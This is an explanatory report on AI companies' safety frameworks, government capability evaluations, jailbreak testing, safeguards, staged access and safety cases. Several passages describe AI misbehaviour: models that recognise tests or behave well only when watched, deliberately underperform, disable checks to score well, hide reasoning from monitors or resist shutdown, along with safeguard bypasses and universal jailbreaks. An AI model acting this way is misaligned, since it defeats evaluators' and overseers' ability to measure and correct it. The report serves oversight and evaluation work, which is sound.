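What counts as crossing the threshold for AI research depends heavily on its wording, which Anthropic clarified in April 2026 and revised again in July. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, but AI tools keep it at the usual rate, then AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. This does not count under the July wording because overall progress has not accelerated.

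Anthropic says it made the change because it wants to detect AI systems improving their successors at an ever faster rate, which a steady trend need not lead to. The argument makes sense, but the change also excludes a situation in which the company has become very dependent on AI for its research. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it is hard to turn into something the company can measure.

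### Companies as their own judges

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also run the company that would profit from the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve any decision that depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks.

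Anthropic points to several checks on its leaders. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the Trust can request an outside review and approves the reviewers. These checks make it harder to hide a bad decision, but they do not let outsiders reverse one. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

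The November announcement is some evidence against the idea that companies will always interpret thresholds in their own favour. Anthropic declared that it had met a safety threshold while preparing to sell shares, when it had good reason to look like a normal business. But it also had a legal reason to disclose the risk, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a share offering. The disclosure may therefore have been due as much to securities law as to the company's safety framework.

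### Revision under competition

The most serious criticism is that companies weaken their promises when they become hard to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped the unconditional version of this commitment in February 2026, two weeks after saying it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold it then used.

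OpenAI had already made a similar exception. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that the company may change its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that, under the same revision, OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk.

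Anthropic defends its change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do research on the strongest models. This is the same rivalry as in the two-country example, but between companies.

The argument has force, but a company could use it to justify almost any risk that a competitor is also taking. Anthropic tries to limit this. If it believes the risk from the whole industry is high and wants to continue partly because others would anyway, it must say so in its Risk Report and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

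Companies sometimes show restraint despite competition. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay also had a commercial cost. Amodei argues that such decisions can start a "race to the top", because skilled staff prefer responsible employers and other companies then copy the practices that attracted them. The spread of safety frameworks gives his argument some support, although much of it followed the Seoul deadline.

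Frameworks that depend on what competitors do also require good information about those competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough evidence to know whether its conditions for delaying a model apply. Two companies could therefore each be willing to match the other's precautions, yet both go ahead without them because neither can see what the other is doing.

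## Testing for dangerous capabilities, by companies and by governments

A company can apply a capability threshold only if it can measure what its model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators all measure this with capability evaluations. They decide on a question, choose relevant tasks, try to draw out the model's full ability, compare the result with human performance and score it. A poor choice at any stage can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

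### How to build a capability evaluation

The question "Is this model good at hacking?" is too vague to test. A narrower question would be whether a model that already has a foothold in a small company's computer network can take over the rest without human help. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network (now abbreviated NAAIMES) advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, list what they are leaving out, and explain how the tasks relate to the real world.

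Evaluators have to use tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. They often start with public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score near the maximum, which evaluators call saturation. Scores are also misleading if the answers were in a model's training data, so some evaluators keep their tasks private.

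Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A model may fail a task because the instructions were unclear, it lacked a tool or it reached its computing limit. Evaluators therefore try different instructions, let the model reason for longer, and sometimes switch off the safeguards that make it refuse. But if they keep adjusting the set-up until the model does well on particular tasks, the score may not carry over to others. To prevent this, NAAIMES recommends splitting the tasks. With 100 tasks, an evaluator might explore with three, tune the set-up on 75 and keep the other 22 unseen for the final score.

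A raw score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Solving 10% of the tasks may be poor or remarkable, depending on how many a specialist would solve. The novice trials that developers run for biological risks include a comparison, because one group works without the model. For hacking, evaluators may instead estimate how long a human expert would need for the tasks.

Scoring is simple when a program can check the answer. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use another language model as a judge, and they need to compare a sample of its verdicts with those of people. They also have to decide how many attempts to allow. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

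1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 30% figure is more useful to a customer who needs reliable work, but the 97% figure is a better guide to what an attacker could do with the model if they can keep trying unnoticed.

Finally, evaluators should read the records of what the model did. Models sometimes get a high score without solving the task, for example by finding the answer online or disabling a check that their code would fail.

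### A hacking test in detail

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI, a British government body, published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It first used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

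Those challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Each of the leading models had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

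Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished and averaged 16 steps.

With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Even if the two models were equally good, there would be about an 11% chance that three successes in 20 attempts would all be Mythos Preview's. The complete takeovers alone are therefore weak evidence that it was the better attacker. The step counts are more informative because they also record how far the unsuccessful attempts got.

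The 20-hour figure is an estimate, so the test is more useful for comparing the models with each other than with people. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

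In other ways the test may have understated the model's ability. Its performance was still improving as it neared the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part that used ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The institute later reported that the version of the model released to selected organisations in April had completed this simulation in three of ten attempts.

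### Where Anthropic's claim held up

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills and finds much better evidence for the leap in exploitation.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of exploitation capability. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The jump in capability therefore looks real, although its size is uncertain.

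GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, as some sceptics had pointed out. But some of those tests used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others were so close to saturation that they could hardly separate the two models.

The index also depends on some judgments. One benchmark contains 898 real flaws, but its designers think only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack that the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, which turns a raw score of 39% into 60%. Most of the benchmarks use the success rate for a single attempt, while others allow eight, 12 or 16 attempts.

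There was no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times the baseline, in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview and with a surge in spending, since Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in usage credits to organisations that used the model to secure their software. An older model could have produced the same rise if it was equally good at finding flaws and organisations had used it 3.6 times as much.

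Curl, a widely used program, was a harder test because people and other AI tools had already checked its code heavily. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. The startup AISLE also claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

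Epoch AI concluded that both Mythos Preview and earlier models were very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's main advantages at this task were probably fewer false alarms and better judgments about which flaws were serious. The evidence on exploiting flaws supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, but the evidence on finding them suggests that defenders without access could still have found many by spending more on older models.

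### What a result can prove

Evaluators who see a model complete a dangerous task know that it can do so under the test conditions, but a failure tells them only that it did not succeed with that set-up, budget and number of attempts. Developers usually need to show that something will not happen, which is harder to prove than showing that it can.

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the trials are independent, the formula for years without a catastrophe gives an upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, of 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but at 1%, ten million such requests would produce about 100,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one failure per ten million requests would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

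Repeated attempts at the same task are rarely independent. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint government exercise in which two models attempted each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. One model got the same result every time on 34 tasks and the other did so on 40, so ten attempts at those tasks revealed little more than one would have.

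Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials. If each of several tasks is repeated m times, n is the total number of trials and ρ is the correlation between repeats, then

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 300 trials were really 30 requests repeated ten times each:

| Correlation between repeats | Effective trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in ten million uses |
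|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5% | 500,000 |
| 1 (repeats always agree) | 30 | 9.5% | 950,000 |

These limits also hold only if real requests resemble the test requests. Attackers look for unusual wording that works and can share it with others, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against them. For risk assessment, NAAIMES suggests looking at a model's worst results as well as its average.

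### Models that recognise a test

The calculation also depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. Some models detect signs that they are in a test, such as an artificial file name or a tool that doesn't work quite like the real one. The Network warns in its July 2026 guidance that models may then change their behaviour. Evaluators can search for cases where a model writes that it may be in a test, but a model may detect the test without writing so. How to measure this is an open research question.

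In the English-language part of their exercise, Seah and colleagues found written signs that models suspected they were being tested, in at least two cases for one model and five for another. In one case, a tester asked an agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. The agent did so, but described the task as an exercise with a fictional character and warned that people should use such simulations responsibly. The researchers attributed much, but not all, of this awareness to unrealistic tools. The tests took place in 2025, so they provide little evidence of how often today's models do the same.

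Here, the agent's suspicion that it was being tested may have made it look less safe than it would be in real use, since it might have refused to commit fraud it believed was real. It is more worrying when a model looks safer than it is, which could happen if it behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching or deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it completes 300 trials without a failure, only 30 of them are informative, and its failure rate could again plausibly be as high as 9.5%. In practice the evaluator wouldn't know the 90% figure, so they couldn't make this correction. More realistic tests would help, but evaluators can't let an agent commit real fraud or attack a real hospital.

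### The Network's joint exercises

Governments can reduce some of these errors by testing together and comparing their methods. The Network has held three joint exercises since the US institute founded it in November 2024. These exercises examined testing methods more than the models, which fits the Network's later name change from "safety" to "measurement".

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Subject | Languages |
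|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Britain, Singapore and the United States ran the tests | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading and general knowledge | 14 in one test |
| February 2025 | Every member except the United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests | 10 |
| July 2025 | Every member except the United States | Two unnamed agents for fraud and data leaks, two unnamed open models for hacking | Fraud, data leaks and hacking | 9 for fraud and leaks |

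#### November 2024: one model, three scores

For the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems but got different scores. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports initial scores of 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The institutes shared their code and records and traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

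The gap was larger on a test of reading comprehension, and it was not due to a mistake. The American institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. If a law had set a threshold at 80, the model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the other two. International thresholds would therefore need a common standard for how testers elicit a model's abilities, as well as a common test.

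#### February 2025: safeguards in ten languages

Singapore ran the main tests in the second exercise. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) also names Japan and Britain among the exercise's leaders. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

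*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers accepted, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest area, with acceptance rates of only about 50% for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, the models' English responses scored about eight and 14 percentage points below those in their best other language.

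An AI judge also scored the responses and disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15% of those in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, the response began with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

Translation also raised legal problems. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, so the prompt was no longer a valid test there.

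#### July 2025: agents

The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

In the fraud and leak tests, each agent had 156 tasks per language and passed a task if it handled it safely, for instance by refusing to help a criminal or by ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. On average, one agent passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. These rates were much lower than in the second exercise, although the models and tasks were different. AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Britain's summary of the results, reports that the two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time. Errors that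 common could hide a difference as large as the one between the two agents.

An agent could get a safe result without having good safeguards. On tasks about sensitive information, one agent passed eight percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, because its tools also failed more often there. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

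The hacking tests also had faults. In one set of tasks, Seah and colleagues found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other model's. The instructions for one task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more capable model might have found a way round such problems, but an evaluator who didn't check the records could conclude that a model was harmless when the test was broken.

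The published findings are inconsistent about which model lost accuracy when testers made its output more random. It is one model in the detailed analysis and the other in the list of recommendations.

One practical lesson from the 2025 hacking tests, about how large a token budget to use, is already out of date. The models in those tests gained almost nothing when testers doubled the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, but in 2026 Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. The testers had warned that more capable models might need larger budgets. An evaluator who used the 2025 budget for a newer model could badly underestimate what it can do.

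The Network does not appear to have published another joint exercise since then. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026, but UK AISI's account of the meeting covers guidance, testing tools and essays, and does not mention a fourth exercise.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026, the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agree that evaluators should:

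- state the purpose of a test before designing it
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its typical performance
- check the quality of both the design and the results
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists
- give margins of error and make tests resemble real use
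- consider other languages and cultures

Several of these points address problems that arose in the joint exercises. If the three institutes had agreed in advance whether to measure the model's best or typical performance in reading comprehension, their scores would have been easier to compare. But the list does not specify how much elicitation is enough, so institutes could follow every point and still get different results.

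The open questions are how evaluators should set priorities, what they should disclose, how flexible their report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. Members also disagree about whether every test needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. A risk model would tie a test to a specific danger, but some useful benchmarks measure general ability without one.

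Some members have since proposed answers. UK AISI reports that the French institute recommends starting with the decision a test is meant to inform, and running cheap tests first to see whether expensive ones are worthwhile. Singapore's institute favours realistic test environments and measures that cover how a system reached its result. Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their methods while withholding details that could help an attacker.

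The guidance that the Network finished in July 2026 is more detailed but narrow. It covers automated tests of models using existing tasks. It leaves out novice trials, tests of safeguards and most of the problems specific to testing agents, although many of its recommendations also apply to agents. Much of the best evidence on severe harm comes from the kinds of test it leaves out, including UK AISI's simulated attack. The Network plans more guidance, particularly on agents.

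### What joint testing lacks

The Network has no guaranteed access to models before their release, and its first two exercises used models that anyone could download. British and American testers did examine an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, but this was an arrangement between two countries and one company. The testers ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The US government's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The EU's AI Office can demand access under European law, but this power does not extend to the Network's other members.

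Joint tests of unreleased models would also need rules on secrecy. Developers would want to protect their trade secrets, and the results could show attackers what a model can do. Sharing private test questions among ten members also gives them more ways to leak. If each member had a 2% chance of a leak each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises on what evaluators should publish, but members would also need to agree on who may see the unpublished information.

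China is not a member of the Network, and American policy makes inviting it harder. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the US government's aims in the Network. The two governments can instead discuss testing through the dialogue on AI they began in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, 2026). Members of the Network can also test Chinese open-weight models without China's help, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, but only once the models are public.

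Finally, the Network has no authority to act on its findings. Its guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and its members have no shared threshold at which they would ask a developer to stop. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI. For now, if a joint test found that an unreleased model could cause severe harm, the Network could warn its members' governments, but only a government with legal power over the developer could delay the release.

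## Safeguards, security and safety cases

When tests show that a model is dangerous, or cannot rule that out, the developer's safety framework calls for protections. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen its inputs and outputs, limit who may use it, guard its weights against theft, and shut it down. These measures protect against different threats, and the evidence that they work is much stronger for some than for others.

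### Training a model to refuse

During training, developers reward a model for declining harmful requests. They also use adversarial training, in which they write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. Refusals stop people who openly ask for help with a crime, but are much less effective against someone determined to get around them.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, safeguards that blocked about 93% of them would still fail against about half of the attackers who tried ten times. This finding covers models released up to mid-2025, and the attackers' success rate had been falling slightly.

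Adversarial training tends to lag behind new attacks because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that an agent is often more likely to comply with a harmful request than the same model working as a chatbot.

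### Filters and monitors

Filters, which developers call classifiers, are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. They are meant to catch what refusal training misses.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model. When a filter triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

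A filter that triggers in a small share of sessions can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a model handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and the filter catches 99% of those (all invented figures). If it triggers in 4% of sessions, it flags 400,000, of which only 990 are malicious. More than 99.7% of the flagged users have done nothing wrong, so the company can't simply ban them. Passing their requests to a weaker model is gentler, but it still gives legitimate users a less capable model. At launch, Fable 5 passed on most requests about biology and chemistry, including those from people working on new medicines.

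Filters and other safeguards have become much harder to get past. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that its testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, roughly 40 times as long. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

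Anthropic reports that outside testers, offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and found none. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Finding none in 1,000 hours rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one success every 330 hours. At that rate, a hundred equally skilled attackers working 40 hours a week could find about 12 a week. The true rate may be far lower, but the test was too short to show it.

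An agent can cause harm without being asked to, and filters on users' requests don't address this. Developers can instead confine the agent to a closed environment (sandboxing), require a person to approve its actions, or monitor its chain of thought. All of these have known weaknesses. Some jobs require agents to reach the outside world, and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. Bengio and colleagues also warn that training a model on what its chain of thought reveals may teach it to hide suspicious reasoning while behaving just as badly.

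### When layers fail together

Because every safeguard has gaps, developers combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. Suppose an attack must get past refusal training, a filter and a monitor, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers at once, perhaps because the layers learned from the same examples. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. If those other failures are independent, the share that gets through is

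0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^3 ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

| | Independent failures | 5% of attacks defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that each layer misses | 10% | 10% |
| Attacks that get past all three | 0.1% | About 5% |
| Successes in 10,000 attacks | 10 | About 500 |
| Chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts | 1% | 40% |

Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both columns, although the second system lets through 50 times as many attacks. An evaluator must therefore ask how often the same attack defeats several layers, and test the system as a whole. Testers should know about all the layers, since a serious attacker would try to learn about them. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer defeated several of them.

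The evaluator should also ask what a new layer adds. A fourth layer that shares the common weakness would leave the 5% failure rate almost unchanged, whereas an independent one that misses 10% of attacks would reduce it to 0.5%. The evaluator should also ask how many attempts an attacker gets before the company notices and closes the account, because even a good set of layers will eventually fail against unlimited attempts.

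### Staged access: Mythos and Fable

With staged access, a developer first gives a model to a small group and widens access as its safeguards improve. This limits how many people could misuse the model and gives defenders time to prepare.

Anthropic began giving partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company was adding about 150 organisations.

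Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that they reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity, and that Anthropic was investigating access through an outside supplier's systems. If each of 200 organisations has a 2% yearly chance of a leak, the same invented figure used for the testing bodies, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 98%. The company can cut off leaked access once it finds out, so staged access can still slow misuse, though not prevent it entirely.

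On 9 June, Anthropic began the second stage by releasing Fable 5 to the public with the new filters. Approved partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, so access now depended on the user as well as the request.

Three days later, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

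Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. Although that figure is good evidence of how well the filter blocks this technique, it is very little evidence of how well it blocks others. Anthropic says that government testers at CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that the government could reimpose the controls.

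The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 that considers how much a bypass adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A scale like this would have helped in June. But as every company's models improve, a given bypass adds less to what attackers already have, so it scores lower on the first criterion even while attackers as a whole become more dangerous.

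Staged access has continued beyond the first release. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers that model only to vetted organisations and releases the same model to the public, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2. According to Sobhan, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, at the US government's request.

### Protecting the weights

Filters, account checks and monitors run on the developer's systems. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without these safeguards and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Nearly every other protection of a closed model therefore depends on keeping its weights secure.

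Companies seem to have done least on securing model weights. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of how well companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments, which found that their record was worst in this area and best on labelling AI-generated content. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, but this makes it hard for outsiders to confirm any improvement since then.

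Large models take longer to steal, which gives defenders more time to notice. A model with 500 billion two-byte weights is a one-terabyte file, which takes about two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that store the weights to ten megabits a second, copying the file takes about nine days, though the limit helps only if someone is watching the traffic.

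Even perfect security for a model's weights would not prevent distillation. Anthropic says it has detected large-scale distillation attempts, which is why Fable 5 has a filter for them.

### Switching a model off

The June order also tested how quickly a company can withdraw a model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time and disabled both models that day. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off all users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

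This is strong evidence that a company can quickly stop public use of a model it hosts. It does not show whether a company could stop a model that resists shutdown, as some have in laboratory tests, or agents that have already broken into other people's computers. It also does not show that a company would act as fast without a legal order, when it would lose customers by withdrawing the model.

Shutting down a model can also harm safety. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair software lost access when everyone else did, and the first American ones regained it two weeks later. Other countries rely on the United States to stop dangerous American models, but it can use the same power to cut off their access to useful ones. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

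### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the protections on the developer's own systems don't cover the copies that others run. In the example with three independent layers, losing the filter and the monitor raises the share of successful attacks from 0.1% to 10%. Further training can then weaken the model's refusals, so the share could be much higher.

Another safeguard is to limit what the model knows. One method, "unlearning", trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can restore the knowledge with little effort. Removing dangerous material from the data before pre-training works better. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, describes a study in which a model that had never seen text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning it later as models protected by other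 methods. Researchers don't yet know which other abilities this works for. Hacking is likely to be difficult to prevent this way, because a model that can write and repair software already has much of the skill it needs.

Before releasing a model, developers could also test a copy deliberately modified to behave harmfully, to see how harmful users might make it, though few reportedly do.

The case for openness is still serious. Most of the world can adapt an advanced model only if someone else publishes it, and Bengio and colleagues mention adapted versions for minority languages and medical notes. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to a foreign company, and independent researchers can examine it for flaws. Open weights also spread power, since no government could have switched off a downloaded model in June 2026.

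Supporters of releasing a model often argue from marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model loses its benefits and prevents little harm. This is a good argument about a single release, but using it for many releases in a row can justify a large total increase in risk. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, it would rise by about 63% in total, since 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63.

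Open-weight models also limit how long staged access is useful. The Singapore Consensus estimates that they are three to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. On that estimate, a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between July 2026 and April 2027. Kimi K3's weak hacking results in July suggest that the earliest date was too pessimistic, but defenders should still use the restricted period to repair software before such a model arrives.

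### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Anthropic's public statements about Fable 5 contain the material for a short one about hacking:

- **Claim:** public access to Fable 5 gives attackers no important hacking ability that they could not get from other available models.
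- **Step 1:** the safeguards stop dangerous requests. *Evidence:* in an outside partner's test, the model complied with no harmful single requests, even when the testers used 30 publicly known bypass techniques.
- **Step 2:** any remaining bypass is narrow or very expensive to find. *Evidence:* the 1,000-hour search.
- **Step 3:** Anthropic would detect a serious bypass before many people used it. *Evidence:* it keeps records of all conversations for 30 days so that it can look for attacks.
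- **Step 4:** nobody can steal the weights. *Evidence:* the launch announcement offers none.

Writing the argument out in steps makes its gaps easier to see. The test in step 1 used single requests, while a real attacker might use a long series of them. The records in step 3 give Anthropic the means to detect a bypass, but don't show how quickly it would detect one. The claim doesn't cover biological weapons or an agent pursuing its own goals, so each would need its own case.

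This argument also needs all four steps to hold, whereas one working layer of defence is enough to stop an attack. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.95^4 ≈ 81%.

A safety case can also fail because of what it claims. Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe enough as long as bypasses stayed narrow, but the government acted on a report of a narrow bypass. Agreeing on a safety case before release would have forced them to settle whether narrow bypasses were acceptable. The case would also have needed a rule for reopening the argument, because a new tool or a stolen file can invalidate old evidence.

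AI developers borrowed safety cases from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site must justify its plans in a safety case, and the regulator can refuse permission to go ahead. Operators must also review their safety cases periodically, since plants age and knowledge improves.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway, and had treated the case largely as paperwork. An AI developer that wants to release its model could make the same mistake. AI developers also know less about how their models work than aircraft engineers know about aircraft, which is one reason why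 the suitability of safety cases for AI is contested.

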